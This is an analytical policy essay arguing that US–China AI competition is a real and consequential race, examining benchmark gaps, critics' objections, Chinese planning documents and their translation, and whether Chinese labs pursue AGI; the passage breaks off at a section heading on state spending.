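# The case that US–China AI competition is a real and consequential race

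## What it means to say the competition is a real race

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and politicians in Washington usually describe their competition as a race. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, says that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and the whole plan is built around winning it. Many academics and policy analysts think this is a mistake. They see competition, as there is in cars or medicines, but no race, and they argue that calling it one makes both countries behave more dangerously. Others answer that the contest would exist whatever anyone called it, that it matters a great deal who is ahead, and that a country that talks itself out of competing will be worse off.

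The argument uses several technical terms. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies train these models on enormous amounts of text, code and images using specialised chips, and *compute* means the chips and computing capacity used to train and run a model. The chips most in demand come from an American company, Nvidia, so the US government can restrict access to them through *export controls*, which are limits on selling chips, tools or technology to other countries. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) explains that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on Nvidia chips built to a reduced specification so that Nvidia could sell them in China under those limits. Most of the big American companies keep their models on their own servers and sell access, while Chinese labs more often release an *open-weight model*, whose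 developer publishes the trained parameters (the numbers that hold what the model has learned) so that anyone can download and run it. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. *Superintelligence* is a system far more capable than any person in almost every field.

### Four claims inside one word

In January 2025 DeepSeek released a chatbot that had cost much less to develop than its American rivals, and within hours it was the most downloaded free app in Apple's store. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, responded with a short speech, which his office published as *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*. He compared the moment to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that set off the space race in 1957. He said that China was catching up and warned, "If America falls behind China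 on AI, we will fall behind everywhere". He called AGI "the ultimate goal" and said that America must not let China get there first.

Schumer makes four different claims in that speech: that the two states are rivals, each seeing the other as a threat; that each is trying to outpace the other in AI; that both are pursuing the same goal, AGI; and that the country in front gains something large. Although these claims are fairly easy to separate, people who say "race" tend to mean all four, and people who deny that there is a race have often refuted only one.

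Two governments can be rivals without trying to outpace each other in AI. They can distrust each other for decades and still leave AI to their companies, which have their own reasons to hurry. Google would be chasing OpenAI even if China had no AI industry. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the defence analyst Paul Scharre disputes that there is an arms race in spending, since AI takes up roughly 1% of the US Department of Defense's budget, and he prefers the term "adoption competition". The 1% figure is a fair reason to drop the phrase "arms race", but a weaker reason to doubt that the two states are trying to outpace each other. Private companies pay for most of the building, and governments support them in other ways, such as by issuing permits for power plants and limiting what the rival can buy.

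Two states can also try to outpace each other while aiming at different things. Kyle Chan, a foreign policy fellow at the Brookings Institution, told Ross Douthat (2026), in *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, that it is hard to call the contest a race because the two countries have such different goals for AI. Suppose that American labs are after AGI while Chinese planners mostly want cheap, capable AI in factories, offices and phones. Each side might watch the other's progress nervously, but neither could win a race because they would not be trying to reach the same goal.

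Even when two countries pursue the same goal, reaching it first may not matter much. Sam Roggeveen, in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, compares AI to nuclear weapons. It mattered enormously which country got the bomb first during the Second World War, but it is much less clear that coming second, or even third or fourth, made a great difference in the Cold War. Roggeveen builds on the writer Dan Wang, who doubts that AI will give anyone a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival. Wang argues that Chinese labs are so close that they would probably reach superintelligence soon after an American lab did. Unless the advantage were decisive immediately, the United States would lose its monopoly, as it did with the bomb.

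A lead in AI can matter a great deal even if nobody is heading for AGI and there is no finish line. Navies competed for centuries without one, and having the weaker navy still put a country at a disadvantage.

"Real" and "consequential" should be defined without assuming AGI. The competition is *real* if each state shapes its AI policy around the other, for reasons that would still hold if the competition were described in different words. It is *consequential* if who is ahead, and by how much, affects something more important than company profits, above all the military balance and the political freedom of the people affected. A contest that meets both definitions involves rivalry, an effort to outpace the other side and a large prize, but the two states need not be pursuing the same goal.

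### How the two countries stand in late 2026

American companies lead on models, though estimates of the margin vary. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps an index of model capabilities, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States and that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek's V4 model about eight months behind in the spring. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July but fell to ninth by mid-September as American companies released newer models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag was expected to be up to nine months. Analysts at JPMorganChase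 call hardware the clearest American advantage. But China now runs a cluster of 100,000 home-made AI chips in Zhengzhou, which could meet 5 to 10 percent of the country's demand for AI output if it did nothing else, according to Li (2026) in *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, written for the state newspaper Global Times. China has the advantage in energy. It generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, and aims to add 1,500 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, more than the European Union's entire installed capacity, as Yew and Wen (2026) report in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*. China also has momentum in adoption. A Bloomberg analysis, summarised in Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026), found that Chinese companies were deploying advanced models faster and increasingly winning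 customers around the world on price.

*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-owned China Daily, puts the gap in model performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. That figure and the eight-month estimate can both be right, because every good model now scores near the top on well-known tests, which shrinks the differences. In the CAISI results, DeepSeek V4 got 90% on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The gap was wider on tests whose contents developers had little or no chance to see in advance, at 46% against 79% on abstract puzzles and 44% against 78% on a private programming test. DeepSeek's own selection of tests placed V4 about two months behind. The American testers' results are more credible because they committed to their list of tests before seeing the results, though they work for one side in the competition.

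British testers have reached similar conclusions. The joint British and American *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. The British testers had earlier estimated that open models in general were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The lead is therefore roughly half a year, and probably somewhat shorter than in early 2025. A gap this small means that effort on either side could plausibly change the order, though it does not prove that either state is trying to outpace the other.

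### Why critics say there is no race

*The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), sets out the critics' position at length. Its first argument is that the race has no clear end. The Action Plan compares AI to the space race, which ended with the Moon landing, but military AI is a continuing accumulation of dangerous capabilities in which either side may be ahead for a while. Arbel and Tokson argue that a country could win for good only by using a temporary lead to disable its rival permanently, whether by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. If policymakers mean this by winning, they write, they should say so publicly.

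Arbel and Tokson next argue that knowledge spreads, so a leader who speeds up also speeds up the follower. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI later overtook Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through problems at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, and four months later DeepSeek had a model of the same kind. Followers can also use *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic has documented campaigns by three Chinese companies that ran more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Arbel and Tokson admit that countries have held leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, because those leads depend on factories,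 capital and craft knowledge that nobody can copy from a paper.

The figures on model capability only partly support the view that leaked ideas let rivals catch up quickly. DeepSeek took four months to respond to OpenAI's o1, which is also the smallest gap Epoch AI has recorded between American and Chinese models. But ideas have been leaking since at least 2023, and the Chinese labs have still not drawn level. Something else must be keeping the American labs ahead, and compute is the obvious candidate. Like the lithography machines needed to make chips, compute is harder to copy than ideas.

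The two professors think the economic case for racing is weaker still. Customers switch between AI models according to cost and convenience, and the market has few of the network effects that let one firm lock it in. They consider whether an AI system could improve itself and so compound its builder's lead, but that would produce a lasting advantage only if the growth were exponential. They expect diminishing returns instead, with hardware and electricity as the final bottlenecks, and China has plenty of electricity.

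A race could cause several harms. If one country seemed about to acquire a weapon that would neutralise its rival's defences, the rival might strike first, perhaps with nuclear weapons. Haste leads laboratories to skimp on testing and armies to hand decisions to machines. Building superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe would be "a race toward a brick wall". Talking about a race may also create one. Arbel and Tokson invoke the *security dilemma*, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Liu and Widder trace such a loop in the case of DeepSeek. American controls led to downgraded chips, the Chinese lab did well with them, and American officials took its success as grounds for more controls.

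Arbel and Tokson do not deny that the United States and China are rivals, and they think an American lead is worth having and protecting through policy on chips, data centres and power. They reject the claims that the two states are racing toward a common finish line and that the prize is enormous. They see an AI lead as like a lead in any other globally competitive industry, and think governments should weigh its benefits against its costs, as they do with prescription drugs or cars.

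### The reply in five premises

Someone who thinks the race is real can grant a surprising amount of this. There may be no finish line, and knowledge certainly leaks. The argument for the *race frame*, the description of the competition as a contest in which being ahead matters greatly and slowing down means losing, runs as follows:

1. China's leaders intend to lead in AI.
2. They have the means to turn civilian AI into state power.
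3. The outcome matters for the military balance and for political freedom.
4. The rivalry has causes that a change of language will not remove.
5. A side that stops competing will be exploited.

None of the five claims mentions AGI. The claim about intent requires only that Beijing wants to be in front, which its planning documents can confirm or refute, and it would hold even if Chinese leaders had no interest in human-level machines. The claim about means is needed because a chatbot company's lead is harmless to other countries until a state can draw on it. The claim about stakes responds directly to Arbel and Tokson, because if AI changes who would win a war or who can silence whom, it is not like cars. The claim about causes answers the charge that talk of a race creates the rivalry. If China and the United States would distrust each other anyway, over Taiwan for instance, then such talk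 is mostly a symptom of that distrust, and dropping the word "race" would not reduce it. The premise about exploitation is needed to move from describing the race to recommending what to do about it.

American leaders of both parties have emphasized the stakes and the danger of falling behind, and have argued much less for the rest of the claim. In his foreword to the White House plan, President Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a requirement of national security. Vice President JD Vance told world leaders at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He has also raised the fear, in a remark quoted by Arbel and Tokson, that if America pauses and China does not, Americans could all be "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." That remark covers both political freedom and exploitation. Pete Hegseth,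 the Secretary of Defense, has gone furthest, asserting that in military AI "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, meaning AI systems that do not reliably do what people intend.

Some people who repeat the argument profit from it. Arbel and Tokson cite technology lobbyists who invoked China to support a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The argument can still be sound, but their self-interest is a reason to check each premise separately rather than accept them all because senators of both parties do.

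The premise about exploitation also supports less than people who use it often claim. It depends on the premise about stakes, because a country that falls behind in a contest with a small prize has not lost much. It is a reason for a country not to stop alone, but it does not address both countries stopping together, which became a realistic subject for talks when Trump and Xi Jinping put AI on the agenda of their meetings in the autumn of 2026. And it does not show that a safety test counts as stopping. Vance and Hegseth need that claim for their argument, and it is the one Arbel and Tokson most want to rebut.

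Politicians who agree that the United States is in an AI race with China still disagree about how to run it. Trump, whose administration made winning the race the goal of its AI policy, gave Nvidia permission to sell its advanced H200 chips to China. In *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Donald Trump's Reckless Decision*, Schumer condemned the decision as helping China in its effort to beat the United States.

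## What China's leaders say they want from AI

China's leaders publish their plans for AI, so the claim that they intend to lead in it should be the easiest of the five premises to check. But people on both sides tend to check it by picking a quotation, such as a line about "superiority" to argue that there is a race, or one about AI as a public good to argue that there isn't. Few mention who wrote the line, whether any official had to act on it, or what the Chinese words were.

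### Rank, obligation and translation

In China, the Communist Party sets priorities and the government turns them into plans. For the current five-year plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, the Party's Central Committee approved a list of priorities in October 2025, and the legislature, the National People's Congress, passed a more detailed plan in March 2026. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET 2025) describes the Party's list as "highly authoritative". *Plenums and Plans in China* (Harris 2026) traces its contents to earlier statements by the leadership. A position that appears in those statements, the Party's list and the final plan is settled. Documents from the State Council, China's cabinet, rank a step lower, and a minister's remarks to the press carry much less weight.

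A high-ranking Chinese policy document is not necessarily binding. The cover notice of the State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) orders every province and ministry to "carefully implement" the plan, which leaves them considerable discretion. The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, in EUCLERA's English translation, is more precise, labelling each of its 20 headline indicators "binding" or "anticipatory". The binding ones cover schooling, carbon emissions, clean energy, air, water, forests, grain and energy supply. Every indicator for innovation is anticipatory, including growth in research spending of more than 7% a year, which is below the 9.1% China achieved in 2025. None of the 20 is about AI, so a provincial governor who neglected AI would miss no binding target. Neglecting it would still be unwise. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year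 Plan* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, points out that five-year plans shape budgets, regulation and officials' incentives for years.

Xi Jinping's best-known remarks on AI come from the summary of a Politburo study session. At these sessions, an expert lectures the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership, Xi gives a speech, and the state news agency Xinhua publishes a summary. The summary has no legal force, but officials read it for instructions. *Xi Jinping Calls for 'Healthy Development' of AI* (2018), from DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy, quotes the scholar Yiyi Lu, who lists sending signals to lower officials and improving the leaders' image among the sessions' purposes, so the summaries are also partly publicity.

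Translation can also mislead English readers. The word 安全 means both safety from accidents and security from enemies, so a passage that seems to be about AI safety may be about protecting the state. State media also publish less in English than in Chinese, so the official English version of a text may be less complete than the one Chinese officials received.

### The 2017 plan and its 2030 goal

The most quoted Chinese ambition comes from the State Council's plan of July 2017, which DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017) translates in full. China was to be in step with the most advanced countries by 2020, and some of its technologies were to lead the world by 2025. By 2030 its theories, technologies and applications should all reach "world-leading levels, making China the world's primary AI innovation center", with a core AI industry worth more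 than 1 trillion yuan, up from 150 billion in 2020.

"Primary" is a translator's choice. Xinhua's English-language article *China accelerates AI development to build AI innovation center* (2024) uses both "the world's major AI innovation center" and "a major global AI innovation center". The Chinese adjective, 主要, can mean either "primary", which implies a single centre, or "major", which allows several, and Chinese has no articles to settle the matter. Even on the mildest reading, the plan is still ambitious, because the same sentence sets the goal of world-leading technology and the plan's opening lines call for a "first-mover advantage".

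The State Council described AI as "a new focus of international competition", observed that the major developed countries were already treating it as a matter of national strategy, and concluded that China must "firmly seize the strategic initiative". It also hoped that AI would revive economic growth, help care for an ageing population and maintain social stability. It acknowledged that China lagged in areas including basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

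The plan covers risk at greater length than its reputation suggests. It calls for development that is "safe, reliable, and controllable", accountability in the design of AI systems, and an early-warning system. It directs officials to focus on employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term.

China's AI boom began before the plan. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) reports that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily well before the government set any targets, and that the bureaucracy followed, "lurching into motion." This is a reason not to assume that everything Chinese companies do carries out a state plan.

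### Xi's two study sessions

At the Politburo's first study session on AI, in October 2018, Xi said that developing the technology would help China "gain the initiative in global science and technology competition", and that China had to keep the core technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". He spoke at greater length about the economy, which he said urgently needed innovations like AI as it moved from fast growth to what the Party calls high-quality growth. He spoke briefly about risk, using the same language about keeping AI reliable and controllable.

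Readers took very different things from what Xi said. Bishop (2018), who writes a newsletter on Chinese politics, saw a bid for the "commanding heights" of AI, which the Party regards as the main technological battleground of the future. *Advance AI to spur economy, Xi urges* (2018), an English report in the state newspaper China Daily, led with growth. Both accounts had a basis in what Xi said, because he had treated competition and growth as one project, and each emphasized the part that suited its audience.

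The second session took place on 25 April 2025, three months after DeepSeek's success. In CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi explains what China must do to "seize this critical moment and win superiority in the field of AI". *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS, translates the same words as "take the lead and gain an advantage". CSET's wording sounds more combative. The Chinese, 赢得优势, does not specify over whom China would gain the advantage. Xi also acknowledged "shortcomings and weaknesses" in basic theory and core technologies.

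His remedy was to use the "new nationwide system", the leadership's term for concentrating state, company and university resources on chosen technologies. That translation comes from China Policy's *Politburo studies AI developments* (2025); other translators prefer "new whole-of-nation system". Kristy Loke, an independent researcher who contributed to DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, describes the system as looser than the central command its name suggests. In her account, the state supplies organisation and money, and accepts that markets are better at producing the breakthroughs.

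In the same speech Xi said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges". He called for faster work on laws and ethical rules, and for systems of technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment described this as Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns up to that point. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI noted that Chinese leaders had never before called AI risks unprecedented, but that Xi named no particular risk.

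Xi used the word "controllable" in two senses, only one of which suggests caution about AI. When he called for "autonomously controllable" (自主可控) chips and software, he meant that China should not depend on foreigners for them. Only when he paired the word with safety and reliability did he mean that people should be able to keep AI under control.

Xi asked the same officials on the same afternoon to catch up faster and to prepare for emergencies, and he did not present superiority and control as a trade-off. In Paris, Vance had treated worry about safety as a way of losing. The contrast is only mildly reassuring, because there is nothing in Xinhua's account about which instruction officials should put first when a safety test would delay a product, the decision that matters if the two countries are racing.

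### From "AI+" to the 15th Five-Year Plan

Four months later the State Council published *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), a set of "opinions", or policy instructions, on spreading AI through science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and international cooperation. It sets a target "penetration rate" for AI agents and new smart devices of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, with a fully "intelligent economy" by 2035. It does not define the rate, so nobody could say for certain whether China had reached it. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, argues that such numbers serve as signals to officials and companies of where Beijing wants their effort to go. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, coordinates the work, and local governments adapt it to their conditions.

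The AI+ opinions describe the practical risks of deploying AI: opaque models, made-up answers and biased algorithms. They present foreign countries as partners and don't mention international competition. From this document alone, one would conclude that China had an ambitious industrial policy and no particular interest in a race.

The five-year plan of March 2026 is harder in tone. Its first chapter describes major-country rivalry as "more intricate and intense than ever" and sets the aim of securing "strategic initiative in fierce international competition". The planners want China to hold "a leading or co-leading position globally in more fields". They promise to improve the new nationwide system and to take "extraordinary measures" ("unconventional" in EUCLERA's translation) to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials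 and biomanufacturing. AI is not on that list, although it needs the chips and software that are. It appears in the plan's next section, among frontier technologies such as quantum computing.

The plan leaves "extraordinary measures" undefined. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* found an explanation in the journal of the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. The journal's examples of unconventional means were the American CHIPS and Science Act and the European Chips Act, with their subsidies and local-production rules. In this explanation at least, the phrase that sounds most like mobilisation for war refers to fairly ordinary measures that the United States and the European Union already use.

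The planners also say they will explore paths to 通用人工智能, which Trivium calls the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. But the term can equally mean "general-purpose AI". Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, argues in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) that it stresses the range of uses, while American definitions stress resemblance to human intelligence. The verb "explore" is probably more informative than the noun, because it commits the planners to no date or method. The government's work report for 2026, which sets the tasks for the year, does not mention the subject. The goals of Chinese laboratories and the purposes of Chinese spending are a separate question.

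The planners repeat much of Xi's 2025 language on control. They want risk management throughout the life of an AI system, stronger security assessments and registration of algorithms. They single out data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy as harms in the passage on regulation.

Commentators have emphasized how often the 15th Five-Year Plan mentions AI, but their counts differ. Martin Chorzempa, of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, counted 52 uses of the term, against six in the previous plan. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence* gives more than 50 for the draft that delegates received before the vote. Concordia AI refers to "all 30 mentions" without explaining its method. It may be counting passages rather than words, since a single box on AI+ repeats the term in six headings. On any of these counts,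 AI gets more attention than in the previous plan, but commentators disagree about the new plan's tone. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) finds it "remarkably subdued", while Paul Triolo, writing in the DigiChina forum, sees a sharper and more security-driven agenda than before.

### Beating America, doing without it, or getting richer

China's leaders might want to beat the United States, to stop depending on it, or to make their country richer. Specialists who read the same summary of Xi's 2025 speech disagreed about China's aims. Loke concluded that Beijing thinks it can win the competition through AI adoption and is not racing to build AGI. Triolo concluded that it was "game on for AI supremacy". Kevin Neville, another contributor, thought China was doing what governments everywhere do in an unstable world.

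Growth gets the most space, taking up nearly all of the AI+ opinions and a large part of both study sessions. The language becomes urgent when the subject is independence. The planners reserve their extraordinary measures for "weak links" in supply chains, which are largely things that foreigners could refuse to sell. The evidence that China's leaders want to beat the United States is weaker. It consists of phrases such as "first-mover advantage", "strategic initiative" and "superiority", and the plan's chapters on technology never name the United States.

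China's wish to lead in AI predates the sweeping American chip controls that began in 2022. In 2017, the State Council was already lamenting the country's lack of high-end chips and calling for a first-mover advantage. The controls made self-reliance more pressing, and the 2026 plan is the first Beijing has written since they began. A critic of the race frame could therefore argue, with some justification, that Beijing's urgency about making its own chips is a response to Washington's restrictions.

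American documents are blunter. The phrase "leading or co-leading position" is modest compared with the "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance that Trump wants. Chorzempa compared the two countries' plans and found them strikingly similar. Both treat AI as crucial to strategic competition and aim to accelerate it. The Chinese planners write of storming "heavily fortified positions", but Chinese officials used the same military language about reducing rural poverty, so it proves less than an English reader might think. If the Chinese wording is evidence of a drive for supremacy, the American wording is stronger evidence of one. Triolo thinks Chinese leaders have already drawn that conclusion about the United States. He reports a growing sense in Beijing that the United States means to reach AGI first and use it to gain a decisive strategic advantage over China.

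### Cheap talk and costly signals

People who study bargaining distinguish two kinds of evidence about what someone intends. *Cheap talk* is a statement that requires no sacrifice from the speaker, so a liar would make it as readily as an honest person. A *costly signal* is an action that requires enough sacrifice that someone who did not mean it would be unlikely to take it.

Xi's most recent major speech on AI is little evidence of what he wants. Speaking in Shanghai in July 2026, he asked an international audience how humanity should "get along with thinking machines" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). Ng and Chan (2026) report in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* that he called for global cooperation and objected to the "overstretching" of national security. A leader who sincerely wanted to share AI would give that speech, and so would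 one who wanted American chip controls lifted while he caught up. Hawks in Washington are right to discount it, but they should be equally skeptical of "win superiority", which a leader might say to rouse his officials regardless of what he expected to achieve.

Plans and study sessions are better evidence of what China's leaders want than a conference speech, because people in China act on them. If the government announced goals it didn't hold, companies and provinces would work on the wrong things. Charles Sun, a fellow at Yale, points out in the DigiChina forum that the Chinese company Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei's chips before the plan was final, because compatibility with Chinese hardware had become a practical requirement for large public contracts.

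China's financial measures are better evidence of what its leaders want. China's finance ministry has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products when public bodies compare bids. Subsidies have reportedly halved electricity costs for some data centres that use Chinese AI processors. Loans to small and medium-sized technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, Triolo notes, and some large banks were aiming to increase lending to innovative companies by around 30%. Arcesati cites a Bloomberg report that the government was planning up to 500 billion yuan in further subsidies for chipmakers.

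China limits its use of foreign AI chips even when it could buy more of them. After the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to Chinese customers, Arcesati describes Beijing letting companies use foreign chips for more advanced tasks while steering data centres toward domestic ones, to give firms like Huawei time to catch up. A government that cared only about growth, or that expected a sprint to AGI to decide the contest within a year or two, would let its companies buy the best chips available. Accepting worse chips now makes sense if China's leaders expect a long contest and fear that the United States will cut them off during it.

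This supports the first premise, though in a weaker form than the famous quotations suggest. The texts and the spending are strong evidence that China's leaders want to be at the front in AI without depending on other countries. The evidence that they want to be there alone is much weaker. It depends heavily on the words "primary" and "superiority", for which other translators, including Xinhua's own, chose milder terms. But the weaker aim is enough to produce a contest, because even if Beijing would be content with self-sufficiency and parity with the United States, that is incompatible with Washington's declared goal of unchallenged dominance.

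## Whether China is trying to build AGI

The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in September 2025, calls the AGI race a "powerful, yet misleading narrative". It argues that American companies are racing, while China's strategy puts long-term development first. A year later the same magazine ran nearly the opposite argument. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and Z.ai released GLM 5.2, it described the shock among people who had thought that Chinese labs weren't focused on the frontier. It said these people had seen Beijing put AI to work in the economy and wrongly concluded that China was "not AGI-pilled".

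ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, published an anonymous essay in early 2025 that defines being "AGI-pilled" as believing that AI able to outdo people at essentially all mental work is likely within years rather than decades, and so is worth enormous investment now. The term matters to the dispute because someone can want AGI, and even pay for research on it, without believing that.

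Other specialists divide along similar lines. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (early 2026) argues that Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products, a fundamentally different bet from the American one. But Johnson's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) traces a line of AGI projects and policies from 2017 onwards. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) says outright that the two countries are racing to build AGI, and attributes that goal to Chinese companies, research institutes and the national government. The evidence about each of these three is quite different.

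### What the companies want

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said, "Our destination is AGI." Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called AGI his company's ultimate goal. He argued that because wages make up about half of the world's economic output, a machine that could do most of what people do would create the largest industry in the world. Johnson reports that by September 2025 Wu was calling AGI a certainty and superintelligence the real goal.

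Leaders of several of China's best-known labs have talked about AGI, although Brookings treats Liang and Wu as exceptions in an industry that doesn't talk much about it. The ChinaTalk essay also quotes Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (now Z.ai), on planning for AGI and aiming to lead the world. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years", and Yan Junjie of MiniMax compared the road to it with the Long March. Yang and Tang run the labs whose models caused the shock of 2026, which would have been less surprising to anyone who had taken them at their word.

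There are reasons not to take them entirely at their word. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, described his route to AGI in an interview shortly before the company went public, and Alibaba profits from demand for AI because it rents out the computers that run it. Other Chinese executives are less enthusiastic about AGI. Robin Li of Baidu has said that today's most powerful AI is far from AGI. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, thinks China should use AI on practical problems and leave the philosophical questions to the Americans. But American founders also have a financial interest in promoting AGI, and few people conclude from this that OpenAI isn't trying to build it.

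The companies' actions are more informative, and the best guide to them is Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. American labs mostly expect to reach AGI through *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI gets good enough at programming and research to build a better successor, which then does the same. Whoever starts this loop first would get further and further ahead of the others. Many Chinese researchers envision a loop that runs through the physical world. A model learns to handle images and sound as well as text, then learns to predict how its surroundings will respond to an action. A robot body carries out the action, and the result is used to train the model further. Wu defends this route by arguing that text and pictures contain only what people have already expressed, so a system that learned from nothing else would eventually run out of things to learn.

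The physical loop is slow because a robot can't fold a million shirts overnight the way a program can run a million tests. If Chinese labs were betting on it alone, an American lab would have little reason to fear that they would reach AGI first through software.

Some Chinese organisations are also using AI to develop AI. Qian points to the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab, which built a system that records how AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision) use their tools, and feeds the records back into training. The institute says the system also found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Neither organisation used the phrase "recursive self-improvement", but Qian doesn't think they were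 hiding anything. Automating programming is useful whether or not a company believes in AGI, so one that only wants to save on engineers can still end up doing much of what American companies are doing.

An analyst who searches Chinese speeches for the word "AGI" will miss work that matters. But an 80% share of code is only evidence that MiniMax's engineers have good tools, which most software companies would like, and not that anyone there is trying to start an intelligence explosion.

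Recent models show at least that some Chinese companies are aiming for the frontier. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max each have more than 2 trillion parameters (Chan, 2026, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*), and a company content to make cheap chatbots would not build a model that size. Chinese developers of very large models still compete aggressively on price (Chang, 2026, *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*). They are pursuing the frontier and the mass market with the same products, so their efforts to win customers don't show that they have given up on the frontier.

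### Money and chips

If Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, their budgets are small by American standards. ChinaTalk gives figures for 2024 and for pledges made in early 2025, and Brookings gives the American total for 2026.

| Who is spending | Period | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together, on AI | 2026 | $650 billion |
| Amazon | 2024 | $77.8 billion |
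| Microsoft | 2024 | $75.6 billion |
| Google | 2024 | $52.6 billion |
| Bank of China's AI support programme | five years from 2025 (average) | $28 billion |
| Alibaba, on cloud and AI infrastructure | three years from 2025 (average) | $17.5 billion |

Alibaba's pledge was the largest that any private Chinese company had made for AI infrastructure, and more than it had invested in the previous decade. If four Chinese companies each spent at that rate, their total would be $70 billion a year, about a ninth of what the four American companies have announced for 2026. The comparison is rough, because the Chinese pledge is more than a year older than the American figure and Alibaba may have raised its budget since. But the budget would have to be several times larger to change the comparison much.

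The Bank of China's 1 trillion yuan is also less focused on AGI than it appears from the headline figure. It covers robotics, biomanufacturing, new materials and low-altitude aircraft as well as data centres, and state banks are not known for funding speculative projects.

The ChinaTalk essay is written as a debate, and its two speakers disagree most sharply over what the gap shows about China's intentions. The believer says that Chinese companies would build giant clusters if American export controls let them buy the chips. The sceptic replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but scattered them across small data centres where many sat underused. On this view, the constraint was a lack of belief, since anyone convinced that AGI was close would have gathered the chips in one place.

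In early 2025, sceptics could reasonably cite China's lack of a large AI cluster as evidence that it wasn't trying to build AGI. That argument no longer holds, because China now has a cluster of 100,000 domestic chips in Zhengzhou. The cluster could serve ordinary customers as well as train a frontier model, so it doesn't prove that China is trying to build AGI.

Both speakers give spending too much weight as evidence of what Chinese companies want. A company that can't legally buy the best chips won't budget for them, however ambitious its founder. Beijing's limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 reflect the state's aims rather than the companies', since labs short of compute would presumably have bought as many as they could get.

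A shortage of chips has made Chinese engineers very good at economising on them. Brookings describes mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network runs for any given piece of text, and quantisation, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 on difficult reasoning tasks, probably with far less compute, although distillation from American models may explain some of that. These techniques make a model cheaper to sell, but they also get more capability out of each chip, so a company pursuing AGI with too few chips would use them just as a company pursuing low prices would.

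### What the state pays for

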